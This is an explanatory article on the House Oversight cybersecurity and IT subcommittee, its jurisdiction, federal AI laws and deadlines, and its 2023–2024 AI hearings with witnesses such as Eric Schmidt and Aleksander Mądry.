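# The House Oversight Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation and its AI hearings

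## What the subcommittee is and which federal AI rules it oversees

The House Oversight Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation ("the subcommittee") is a panel of the US House of Representatives that examines how federal agencies manage, secure and use technology. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, has chaired it since its creation in early 2023. Its first hearing, on 8 March 2023, was about artificial intelligence (AI). At later hearings, members have questioned White House and agency officials, companies and researchers about the government's own AI, White House policy and deepfakes, which are images, videos and voice recordings that people make or alter with AI to look or sound real. The hearing on 2 December 2026 was about AI-enabled cyber incidents.

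The subcommittee checks whether agencies carry out what Congress and presidents have ordered, and it can work on new bills, but it doesn't run AI programs or write regulations. Its power in both oversight and legislation depends a good deal on the full committee.

### Powers, and who holds them

The subcommittee is part of the House Oversight Committee, chaired by James Comer, a Kentucky Republican. The full committee was called the Committee on Oversight and Accountability in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024) and became the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in the 119th (2025 to 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes the change in *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. Federal News Network, citing a draft, reported that the committee's leaders split an older subcommittee on government operations in two in 2023, and one half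 became Mace's subcommittee.

The committee's rules for the 118th Congress, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2023), gave the subcommittee "legislative and oversight jurisdiction" over information security and privacy, government-wide information technology and innovation, and procurement. By contrast, the national security subcommittee received only oversight jurisdiction, so it could investigate but had no standing authority over bills. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) kept both powers for Mace's subcommittee but moved procurement to the Government Operations subcommittee. Much federal AI law concerns buying AI, so Mace's subcommittee lost a significant part of its jurisdiction over AI, though Comer can still refer particular matters to her.

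Under Rule 7, the subcommittee can hold hearings, mark up legislation (debate and amend the text) and report the result to the full committee. Even if the subcommittee approves a bill, Rule 4 requires the full committee to approve it before it goes to the House. Comer decides whether the subcommittee gets a bill, and he may take it back if he judges that the members cannot agree.

The longer path to law starts when a member introduces a bill. Under Rule X in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, the bill goes to the standing committee that covers its subject. If the committee approves it, the House can vote on it. The Senate must pass the same text, and the president then signs or vetoes it. A hearing does not advance a bill through these steps, but members use hearings to collect evidence and arguments. Mace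 did so in September 2023 while drafting a bill on agencies' use of AI, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024).

The AI Training Act of 2022 took fifteen months to become law, although it was only three pages long and had sponsors from both parties. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced it in July 2021, according to MeriTalk's *President Biden Signs AI Workforce Training Act Into Law*. The Senate passed it that December, the House passed it the following September, and President Biden signed it on 17 October 2022. Most bills do not become law. In the 118th Congress, the House Oversight Committee and its subcommittees held 141 hearings, and the committee advanced 71 bills, excluding those that name post offices, according to the committee's *House Report 118-972*.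 The House passed 50 of those 71 bills, and 19, or roughly one in four, became law.

Two members are enough to take testimony at a hearing. Witnesses submit written statements a day ahead if they can, swear an oath, speak for about five minutes each and then take questions from the two parties in turn, with five minutes per member. The chair may allow longer rounds of up to thirty minutes a side. Written "questions for the record" partly make up for the short time members have to ask about a technical subject. The index to the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) shows that after the March 2023 hearing, Mace sent such questions to three of the four witnesses and the senior Democrat sent them to all four.

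Mace cannot compel anyone to appear on her own. The committee's rules give Comer the power to issue subpoenas and order depositions (sworn questioning outside a hearing), and she needs his approval even for a hearing date. When Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, came in person in September 2023, Mace thanked her and said other invitations had produced "the assistant to the assistant to the assistant." The subcommittee's own leverage comes mostly from questioning officials under oath, in public, with the intention of asking again. At that hearing, Mace said the subcommittee would "keep insisting" that the administration carry out the laws on government AI.

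### Members and witnesses

The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, was Democrat Gerry Connolly of Virginia in the 118th Congress and has been Democrat Shontel Brown of Ohio in the 119th. The subcommittee shrank from eight Republicans and six Democrats in March 2023 to six Republicans and four Democrats in September 2025. Comer assigns the members, but the full committee's ranking member must agree to his choices for the Democratic seats.

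Mace and Connolly had already introduced a bill with Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who also sits on the subcommittee, on preparing federal computer systems for quantum computers. President Biden signed it into law a few months before the first AI hearing. At that hearing, Mace said Congress had managed to be "bipartisan and not crazy" on only a few subjects, including cybersecurity.

The majority controls the witness list, but House Rule XI lets the minority members of a panel call their own witnesses for at least one day of any hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. *House Committee Hearings* (2025), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces this right to a 1970 law and describes it as a "backstop" that members rarely invoke. Usually the two sides negotiate beforehand and the majority invites the people the minority wants. If the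 minority insists on its own day, the chair still sets the date and place and decides whether the witnesses appear together or one by one, and the majority can rule testimony off the subject.

A minority witness therefore normally sits on the same panel as the other witnesses, at the minority party's request. In September 2025 the subcommittee heard from the president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group; the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank; and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. The witness list in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) marks only Turner Lee as a minority witness. The March 2023 list has no such labels, so it doesn't show which party invited whom. Both parties had positions to argue when they picked witnesses, and the larger party usually picked more of them, so the panels are not a representative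 sample of expert opinion.

### Earlier AI hearings

Connolly told the September 2023 hearing that the subcommittee was continuing its "historical leadership in the AI space," and cited Will Hurd and Elijah Cummings. Their hearings were under the same parent committee, but took place before this subcommittee existed.

Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the House Oversight Committee's Subcommittee on Information Technology and held three AI hearings in 2018. The committee's *Game Changers* (2018) lists their dates and subjects. On 14 February, four experts from companies and universities testified. On 7 March, officials explained how their agencies were researching, buying and applying AI. In his *Opening Statement* (2018) at that hearing, Hurd said a first objective was for AI to make every interaction with the federal government quicker, cheaper and more secure. The third hearing, on 18 April,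 covered what the government's role should be. Its witnesses included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic.

That September the subcommittee's two leaders published their conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), which called AI "an immature technology" and discussed its effects on jobs, privacy and bias, and its malicious use. They mainly recommended more federal spending on research. They also wanted agencies that use AI for consequential decisions about people to ensure their algorithms were "accountable and inspectable," an idea close to one in the federal rules of 2020.

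Cummings, a Maryland Democrat who chaired the full committee in 2019, focused more narrowly on facial recognition and was more worried. At a hearing on 22 May, he warned that the government "could monitor you without your knowledge," and members of both parties joined in the criticism, according to Quartz's *Congress found something to agree on facial recognition*. At a second hearing, on federal agencies, on 4 June, Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that the FBI had failed to respond adequately to five of the office's recommendations on its face recognition systems, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition* (2019). Carolyn Maloney, the next chair, held a third hearing, on companies that develop and sell the technology.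 She said it was "just not ready for primetime," according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript.

### Federal AI rules in early 2023

A set of AI rules was already in place when Mace's panel began work. The first was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. The order sets nine principles for civilian agencies that design, buy or use AI (Federal Register, 2020). For example, agencies are to look for uses whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and to keep a way to switch off an application that departs from its intended use. The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out law and policy, 180 days to post a roadmap of the AI guidance it planned.

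The order also created the AI use case inventory, a public list of an agency's current and planned uses of AI. A council of the agencies' chief information officers had 60 days to decide on the format. Each agency then had 180 days to draw up its first list and had to prepare a new one every year. It had to publish each list within 120 days of finishing it. If an agency found a use that broke the principles, it had to plan to fix or retire the application.

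The inventories cover only uses that are neither classified nor sensitive, and the order exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI research and development, and AI inside common products such as word processors. The order also gives nobody a right to sue, so under it an agency that skipped its inventory would have to answer to the White House and perhaps to a congressional committee, but not to a court.

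Congress wrote the inventories into law with the Advancing American AI Act of 23 December 2022. The act required OMB to make agencies keep and publish them for five years, again with exceptions for defense and intelligence. It also gave OMB a year to work out how AI contracts should protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and required it to brief the House Oversight Committee, among others, on its progress.

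The AI in Government Act, of 27 December 2020, asked for more. Congress passed it as one title of a much larger law, and its text now sits in a note to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*. It required OMB to send every agency head a memorandum that would

- inform agency policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify which officials are responsible for it;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to using AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security;
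- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects;
- supply a template for the plans that agencies would then write.

Within 180 days after OMB issues the memorandum, each agency must publish a plan for following it or state in writing that it does not use AI and does not expect to. A delay at OMB therefore delays every agency's plan. OMB must also update the memorandum every two years for a decade.

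The same act also required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring and workforce policy, to identify the skills that AI work requires and create or update an official job category for it. OPM also had to estimate, to the extent appropriate, how many employees each agency had in AI positions, and to forecast how many each would need in two and in five years. The act set up an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing and property agency, to advise other agencies.

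The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (U.S. Congress, 2022), or AI Training Act, is narrower. It requires OMB to provide yearly training for the civilian employees who manage programs, buy goods and services, handle logistics, estimate costs, or develop and test systems. The training must explain how AI works, its potential benefits to the government, and its risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy. OMB must update the material at least every two years and measure how many people take part. The act expires after ten years.

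Counted from the date of each text, the main deadlines fell as follows.

| Due | Who | What | Under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2021 | OPM | Plan and timeline for its workforce tasks, to Congress | AI in Government Act |
| 1 June 2021 | OMB | Roadmap of planned AI guidance | Executive Order 13960 |
| 25 June 2021 | OMB | Draft memorandum for public comment | AI in Government Act |
| 23 September 2021 | OMB | Final memorandum to agencies | AI in Government Act |
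| 180 days after the memorandum | Each agency | Plan, or statement that it does not use AI | AI in Government Act |
| 27 June 2022 | OPM | Skills, job category, staff estimate and forecasts | AI in Government Act |
| 21 February 2023 | OMB | Instruction to agencies to keep inventories | Advancing American AI Act |
| 17 October 2023 | OMB | First AI training program | AI Training Act |

All but two of the fixed deadlines had passed more than eight months before the subcommittee first met on AI. A main subject of its September 2023 hearing was whether OMB and OPM had kept to the deadlines.

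The newest document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. The framework is voluntary for both companies and federal agencies, and it had no deadline. Its core describes four functions for any organization that builds or uses AI: govern, map, measure and manage.

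## The first hearing, March 2023

The subcommittee held its first hearing, "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?", on 8 March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Mace opened with a statement calling for guidelines on AI and a "clear legal framework" to hold companies accountable for what their systems do. Then she revealed that ChatGPT had written every word of it. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, she believed nobody had opened a hearing this way before, though Representative Jake Auchincloss had done something similar on the House floor a couple of weeks earlier.

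It was hard to tell how much of the statement was Mace's own position, but the House Oversight Committee's press office attributed the call for a legal framework to her in *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023). When she announced the hearing, she had asked for guardrails but also warned that "government overreach and inaction" could stifle innovation, according to the committee's *Mace Announces Hearing Exploring Risks and Rewards Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

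The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had begun an AI hearing at 10 a.m. the same day, four hours before the House hearing was due to start. The Senate hearing opened with a dispute over a minority witness. Ron Johnson, the acting senior Republican, wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Gary Peters, the Democratic chair, replied that witnesses had to appear in person and that he had received Peterson's name only the previous Friday evening, after a month of asking. Johnson said Republicans would stay away in protest, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

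Mace and Connolly got on better. He thanked her for consulting him about the agenda, and the Democrats had a witness on the panel. The House Oversight Committee's web page for the hearing listed Merve Hickok as the minority witness.

### Schmidt on China, platforms and government talent

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, which had announced it would dominate AI by 2030, but he told Mace, "We're not that far ahead." He counted four or five American or British companies with very large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. China had at least one, at the company Baidu, and he said the largest such model outside any company was at Tsinghua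 University in Beijing.

Schmidt did not think secrecy would protect the lead. He had considered an equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb, but thought too many people around the world already had the knowledge. He said China could read the research, although American limits on hardware sales helped. He wanted the government to fund basic research and admit highly skilled foreigners, and he wanted companies to build on the results.

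He also proposed three rules for online platforms. According to Schmidt (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a platform should

- be able to establish where the content it publishes came from;
- know who is behind each user or organization profile;
- publish the algorithms it uses to choose and promote content, and answer for them.

Schmidt added at the hearing that platforms could hide users' identities from each other. He was mainly concerned about misinformation and attacks by foreign states. The rules would apply to sites that spread AI-made content, not to the companies that build AI models. Schmidt said "we all agree" on the rules, but that seems optimistic because identifying every user would end full anonymity on these sites. He didn't say who would enforce the rules.

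Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked what had become of the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had led. Schmidt said the government had adopted about half of its recommendations. He thought the largest omission was a civilian academy for digital skills. Its students would receive training in technology and work for the government in return, much as graduates of the military academies serve in the military. He suggested that states or leading universities could run such programs with federal money.

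Schmidt was less keen when Khanna asked about a service academy for technology. He said the armed forces already had very good people, but under their promotion rules someone brilliant had to "go stand guard duty for a while." He preferred to change the personnel rules. Another witness, Aleksander Mądry, thought agencies should apply AI to their own problems, because people learn the technology best by using it. Specialists could then come into government for three to five years and take what they had learned back to civilian jobs.

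### Mądry on the AI supply chain

Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that people misjudge AI because it communicates like a human. *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) gives examples from the ChatGPT of the time. ChatGPT answered that a pound of feathers and two pounds of gold weigh the same, probably because the question resembles a classic riddle that appears often in its training data. It also generated the claim that no country's name starts with V. Most readers would catch these errors, but Mądry worried that when errors are less obvious, convincing prose leads people to believe the answer or to think they understand how the system reached it.

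Some laws require whoever makes a decision to explain it to the person affected. Mądry thought it would be a mistake to apply this requirement to AI by asking the system to explain itself, because a chatbot can produce text that reads like reasons but may not describe how the system reached its decision.

Mądry also told the members to look at what he called the AI supply chain. Base models are large, general AI systems on which other companies build products. They cost so much to develop that he expected very few companies to compete in making them, while a great many startups would build on them.

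His example was a company that wants to use AI in hiring. It will probably combine models from several vendors, for instance one that reads résumés and one that summarizes interviews, rather than build the system itself. Those vendors may have used tools from other companies, and the chain may start with a base model such as GPT, which powers ChatGPT.

If the base model underrated applicants from a particular high school, every hiring tool built on it would probably do the same. A graduate whom one employer unfairly rejected could try another that used an unrelated method, but employers whose tools share a base model may all reject the same graduate for the same bad reason.

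The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, might then find that the company's hiring policy discriminates. Mądry asked who should take the blame and fix the problem: the employer, the seller of the hiring tool, whoever assembled the data, or the developer of the base model. He left the question open but warned that such a system could fail even if everyone involved had fulfilled their duty of care.

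Mądry thought AI was less suited to being built in layers than ordinary software, where this usually works. Connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves in unpredictable ways, the data behind them may overlap without anyone knowing, and developers cannot guarantee how well their systems will perform. He wrote that more than 900 organizations were already using OpenAI's base models, and asked what would happen to the products built on a base model if it suddenly went offline.

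### Crowder on quantum computing, Hickok on missing rules

Scott Crowder, a vice president at IBM, spoke mostly about quantum computers, which use quantum physics to work on some problems that ordinary computers handle badly. He expected them to improve AI because they find patterns in data by a different method. A bank, for example, might combine a quantum fraud model with an ordinary one and block fewer legitimate card payments. IBM had machines with over 400 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In his written statement, Crowder forecast systems with 4,000 qubits and the first practical use of quantum computing by the middle of the decade.

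Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pressed Crowder on real-world uses, and Crowder acknowledged that nobody had yet shown a practical advantage for quantum computers over ordinary ones. He still wanted Congress to spend more on quantum research. He said governments worldwide planned to invest over $30 billion, half of it in China. IBM, which sells access to quantum computers, had a commercial interest in the answer. The subcommittee invited Crowder back in June 2025 for a hearing on quantum computing and encryption, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript.

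Crowder recommended that each company appoint a lead AI ethics official and set up an AI ethics board, as IBM had done. This would give employees somewhere to take concerns, but the board would be part of the company it advises, and Crowder did not propose any outside check on it.

Hickok chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organization in Washington, and had earlier been responsible for recruitment technology at Bank of America Merrill Lynch. She answered "no" to the question in the hearing's title, saying the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise it needed. She gave examples of harm that had already happened, including hiring algorithms that disadvantaged people with disabilities and police who arrested innocent people because of facial recognition.

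In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) urged OMB to move ahead with its "long-delayed" rules for agencies' use of AI. OMB's memorandum under the AI in Government Act was almost eighteen months late by then. Mace pressed a White House witness about the same delay at a hearing that September, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Hickok also wanted Congress to require more transparency about algorithms, limit their bias and hold technology companies accountable. She thought Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency to assess these issues was a good place to start.

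Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked Hickok about racial bias. He recalled a test in which facial recognition had matched him and about 27 other members of Congress with people who had committed crimes. Hickok replied that the damage could grow as organizations connected their systems. One system's mistaken decision would become another's input, and could shut a person out of jobs, credit and housing in turn. Mądry had described a different problem, in which one flaw in a shared model harms many people.

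The House Oversight Committee majority's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), published the next day, left her out. It quoted the three other witnesses and, among members, only Republicans. It quoted Mądry on how accessible AI had become, but not on the need for government to step in.

### Catastrophic risk and faster wars

Schmidt said that people wrongly imagine the AI of the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on humans. "We are precisely not working on those things," he said. Mace replied, "Not yet." She later asked Mądry whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was "just science fiction." Mądry wasn't too worried about a *Terminator* scenario either. He was more concerned about the "mundane" but corrosive risk that companies would design AI to maximize profit and adoption, as they had done with social media, while children learned to trust a chatbot instead of learning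 to reason.

Schmidt's reassurance was about what companies intended to build. Good intentions may not be enough, though, because he had also told members that large models show unexpected abilities and that "we don't know exactly what they know." No witness made a sustained case that people could lose control of an advanced system. Schmidt came close when Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, asked what frightened the panel most about faulty algorithms. He said he feared a conflict in which a human has one set of incentives, developers have trained the computer toward another outcome, and society wants something else.

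Schmidt's worst fear was a war too fast for people to follow. He imagined North Korea attacking the United States and China stopping the war, all within one millisecond. No human could make decisions at that speed, so a country would have to leave them to machines, and Schmidt couldn't see how to make the machines reliable enough. "I don't have a good solution for that," he said. Mądry shared the worry, but he was more concerned about what could go wrong as countries prepared for such a war than about the war itself.

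Schmidt expected the armed forces to use AI in the near term mainly to watch screens and analyze what they show. He thought AI was not ready to make a "final life critical decision" and might never be.

Schmidt also raised two other dangers. He said AI can help biologists do useful work, but it can also generate "lots of bad viruses." And when Burlison suggested that the cost of the equipment kept AI away from criminals, Schmidt replied that training a model is very expensive, but others can then copy the trained model onto a laptop and run it there. He expected terrorists and other "bad actors" to do so. A policy that monitors only the few companies able to train large models could therefore miss the people who misuse them.

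### Whether to regulate, and when

All four witnesses wanted some guardrails, MeriTalk reported. They disagreed about how much government should do and how soon. Schmidt wanted American scientists and companies to invent the technology while Congress worked "on the edges where you have misuse." When Khanna complained about Europeans lecturing Americans on technology, Schmidt gave what he called a cynical answer, that Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else."

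In her written testimony, by contrast, Hickok expected Europe, as the first to act, to set the rules for the global AI industry. She also described China as pursuing an aggressive regulatory strategy while aiming to lead the world in AI. If she was right about China, the country Schmidt saw as the main rival did not treat regulation and leadership as alternatives. The rules Schmidt himself proposed for platforms would also be fairly demanding regulation.

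In his closing remarks, Connolly said that Schmidt might be right about the Europeans, but that the United States still needed "guidelines and guideposts" before the technology outpaced it. He added that Congress could learn from Europe's rules, even if only what not to do.

He was much less sure that Congress would act. Congress had left social media to entrepreneurs who made enormous decisions about what people could see and say, and he asked Mądry why AI should be different. Mądry called regulation an important tool, but feared that even rushed rules might be too slow for such a fast-moving technology. Mądry told lawmakers to start by asking companies what they are building and why, what their algorithms are supposed to achieve, and how anyone will know whether they achieve it. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* described these questions as "a precursor to regulation."

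The advice suited a subcommittee that can question companies in public but cannot regulate them. But Mace needs Comer's help to compel an unwilling company to answer, and some of the questions would have no good answer even from a willing one, because by Mądry's own account even experts don't understand exactly why a system like ChatGPT produces a particular output. Connolly said he "wouldn't bet the farm" on quick federal regulation, and Mądry replied that this was what worried him.

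### The predictions in 2026

Mace ended by predicting that AI would be "programming AI" within five years, or by March 2028, if it wasn't already. It happened sooner than that, with Anthropic's AI system, Claude, writing more than 80 percent of the company's new production code by June 2026, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reported that AI's share of new code at Google had reached 75 percent by April, up from 50 percent the previous fall, although engineers still had to approve it.

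Developing AI requires deciding what to try as well as writing code, and AI has begun to make some of those decisions too. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, according to the company, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development.

Mace predicted only that AI would program AI, and she was, if anything, too cautious. How much this speeds up progress is a separate question. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's evidence in May and found that a survey about the use of the company's models was too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk.

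Mądry's prediction that "very few players" would compete to build base models is harder to check. The market for AI coding tools became concentrated. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reported that businesses spent $34 billion on these tools in 2026 and that two companies held 70 percent of the market. But these are finished products, so the market share is only indirect evidence about base models. This concentration also fits poorly with his other prediction that startups would flourish further down the chain.

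Schmidt's longest-range prediction was about jobs. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked which jobs AI would create and which it would threaten. Schmidt said he had heard for 20 years that technology would eliminate jobs, yet employers couldn't find enough workers, especially truck drivers, whom automation was supposed to replace. He thought the most likely problem over the next 20 years or so was a shortage of workers, and that workers with a "digital partner" would earn more. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was less confident. She pointed out that Microsoft had announced 10,000 job cuts and, within days, a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. She also named software engineers among the people AI might replace.

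Schmidt's forecast runs to about 2043, so it can't be settled with evidence from 2026, but the coding figures weaken his argument from truck drivers. Automation was slow to take over driving, while AI took over most of the code-writing at Anthropic and Google within about three years of the hearing. The shortage of drivers in 2023 was therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI could change a skilled office job. The figures don't show that either company needs fewer engineers, because cheaper code may lead them to build more software, and people still have to direct and check the work.

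## Hearings on how agencies use and buy AI, September 2023 to March 2024

From September 2023 to March 2024, the subcommittee held four hearings on how federal agencies use AI, buy it and find staff who understand it. Mace complained at the first three that the administration was late with work Congress had ordered, and at the fourth that the White House was doing too much.

### Border searches, cold cases and airports

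Three officials testified on 14 September: Prabhakar; Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer; and Eric Hysen, chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security, who had become its first chief AI officer that day.

Hysen gave three examples of AI at work. At the San Ysidro border crossing in San Diego, a machine learning model flagged a suspicious pattern in a car's crossing history. An officer looked at the flag and sent the car for a second inspection, where officers found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 kilograms of methamphetamine. In Operation Renewed Hope, investigators of online child sexual abuse used AI to enhance old images and get new leads in cold cases. The operation identified 311 previously unknown victims, though Hysen didn't say how many of them investigators found because of AI. At some airports, travelers who opted in could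 check a bag, pass security and board with a photo instead of documents.

The department had picked these successes itself, and Hysen gave no error rates. To judge the border model, members would have needed to know how many innocent drivers it flagged and how many smugglers it missed. Martell defined modern AI as "statistics at scale": developers build a model from data about the past and use it to predict the future. Error rates matter because every such model is sometimes wrong.

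Martell gave the example of a system that labels a school bus as a truck, so the military wants people working alongside the system who can catch and correct such mistakes. Timmons asked how this could work with a swarm of armed drones, whose main advantage is speed. Martell answered that troops would train with the system until they knew when it was likely to fail, and that whoever decided to deploy it would be responsible. This is a weaker safeguard than the one in the school bus example, because people use their judgment before the attack and may be unable to correct an error during it.

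Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican with a background in law enforcement, worried that AI would weaken officers' instincts in the way that satellite navigation has left many people unable to read a map. Hysen replied that AI only supported decisions and that officers remained responsible for them.

Prabhakar said agencies were also using AI to predict the weather and speed up disability claims. She described NIST's framework as "table stakes," since it gives an organization the questions to ask about a system. But she said "nobody actually really quite knows how to" make AI reliably safe and effective.

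### How late the guidance was

Mace said OMB was "more than 2 years behind schedule" with its guidance and OPM was more than a year late in working out how many federal employees had AI skills and how many more the government needed. Under the U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB should have released a draft for comment in June 2021 and the final memorandum by 23 September 2021. Her figure was correct for the draft, but the final memorandum was nine days short of two years late on the day of the hearing. She was right about OPM, whose deadline had passed more than 14 months earlier.

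Mace also cited a white paper that Stanford University's AI institute had published in December 2022. It found that many agencies had not posted the AI use case inventories that the 2020 executive order required, and that others had left out important uses. Homeland Security, for example, had omitted a significant facial recognition program. The paper concluded that "weak and inconsistent implementation" of the legal requirements threatened American innovation in AI. Nobody asked Hysen, who was testifying, about his department's omission, though he had just praised its use of photos to identify travelers.

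Prabhakar called the inventories "very much work in progress." Mace spent much of her five minutes asking how often Prabhakar briefed President Biden and what he said, and raised OMB's delay only in the last 25 seconds, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Prabhakar said OMB was working on the guidance "in a very focused manner" and "We will get there." She gave no date and no reason for the delay. OMB and OPM, the two offices that were late, had no witnesses at the hearing, so members could not question them.

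### The executive order and OMB's draft

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and OMB released its draft guidance two days later. Prabhakar had already told members that both documents were being prepared, though the hearing may have added some pressure.

The order gave more than 50 federal bodies about 150 tasks. Many concerned the government itself, such as hiring AI specialists and training staff, while others affected companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, developers of the most powerful new models had to notify the government and share their safety test results. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations. Cloud providers also had to report certain transactions with foreigners.

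OMB's draft covered agencies' own use of AI. It would require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and meet minimum requirements for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses of AI. It would also let people opt out of AI and have a human review their case instead.

The comment period ended on 5 December, and the subcommittee held a hearing on both documents the next day. According to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), Mace doubted that agencies would meet the order's deadlines because their record was "pretty useless." When Connolly asked whether the order was a good start, the five witnesses agreed that it was, but they differed over what agencies should have to do before buying or using an AI system.

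### Fast adoption or proof first

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the government's greatest risk was adopting AI too slowly. Google DeepMind had just published a model that discovered 380,000 new stable materials. He said that if medicine sped up in the same way, the Food and Drug Administration could not handle all the new drugs. AI could also write thousands of sensible comments on a proposed regulation, and officials would have to read and answer them all. Hammond wanted Congress to push agencies to use AI more aggressively and to pay for training and modernization.

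Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow and the minority witness, said AI was "often a hammer in search of a nail." She wanted agencies to determine, before using AI in a high-risk situation, whether it would do better than an equal investment in improving the existing system. An agency planning to spend a million dollars on a chatbot, for instance, would have to consider what the same money could do for its call center.

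Hammond would probably see this as another source of delay, but his examples partly support Chowdhury. He told Mace that the tax agency's core file dated from the Kennedy administration and that unemployment offices had struggled in the pandemic because their systems were 50 or 60 years old. In such cases, replacing the old software might help more than adding AI to it.

### Common definitions and training data

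Kate Goodloe of BSA, a trade group for business software companies, wanted one approach to buying AI across the government, built on the NIST framework. Under the draft, she said, two agencies could disagree about whether the same product was rights-impacting, and its seller might then face different requirements from each. She also wanted OMB to coordinate its guidance with five other procurement rule updates under way. Connolly asked why NIST should lead rather than OMB or the General Services Administration. Goodloe pointed to NIST's cybersecurity framework, which she said governments and companies worldwide already treated as a gold standard.

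Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a coalition of technology companies that sell to the government, had worked at OMB. He wanted the extra safeguards to apply to fewer uses of AI. For example, OMB could limit "safety-impacting" to a risk of death or serious physical harm, and "rights-impacting" to harms that existing law already addresses, such as discrimination. He also wanted OMB to exempt some cybersecurity tools and let agencies reuse each other's test documents. Goodloe and Nodurft both represented sellers, who would save money under simpler rules, but agencies would also save money if they didn't have to repeat each other's tests.

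Nodurft's request on training data is harder to accept in full. He wanted OMB to state that agencies would not inspect the data behind a product. Companies would give agencies a summary of the data, and agencies would judge the product by its test results and known limitations. Chowdhury told the same hearing that bias in AI comes from the underlying data.

In his opening statement, Connolly described a model that researchers trained in 2017 to recognize cancerous skin lesions in photographs. It seemed to work, but the researchers later found that it was responding to the rulers that dermatologists had placed beside the more worrying lesions. A summary of the data might not have mentioned the rulers, and the model would have passed a test on similar photographs. Testing it on photographs without rulers would have exposed the fault, but a buyer would have needed to think of that test or have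 enough access to the data to notice the pattern.

### Incident reports and licenses

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, had studied how agencies carried out two earlier executive orders on AI and found the results inconsistent. He thought the new order reflected lessons from those failures, since it had clearer definitions and put someone in charge at each agency. But fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates went into public service, and he doubted that agencies could do the work without more of them.

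Ho wanted the government to require companies to report harms from AI, as it already does for cybersecurity incidents and medical devices. It could then see which harms were real, such as wrongful loan denials, and regulate those. He opposed a licensing system that would let only a few companies develop large general-purpose models, because it would concentrate power and shut out independent safety researchers.

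Incident reports are most useful when harms are frequent and small enough to learn from. They would help less against a rare catastrophe, because the first report might come too late. Ho considered the danger that chatbots could help someone make bioweapons "more speculative." Hammond took such dangers more seriously. Though he generally feared too much caution, he praised the order's safety tests for models that might help people create biological agents or cyberweapons.

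### Opting out of the zip code reader

Ho also objected to the proposed right to opt out of AI. He said the Postal Service has used AI to read handwritten zip codes since 1965 and would need to hire thousands of employees just to read digits if people could opt out.

The right would also be awkward to apply. If the recipient held it, the machine would have to read the address to identify the letter as exempt, which the recipient had refused to allow. If the sender held it, workers would have to pull out marked envelopes and sort them by hand. Sorting centers would need staff for this even if few people opted out, and those who did would gain very little, because a misread zip code usually just delays a letter.

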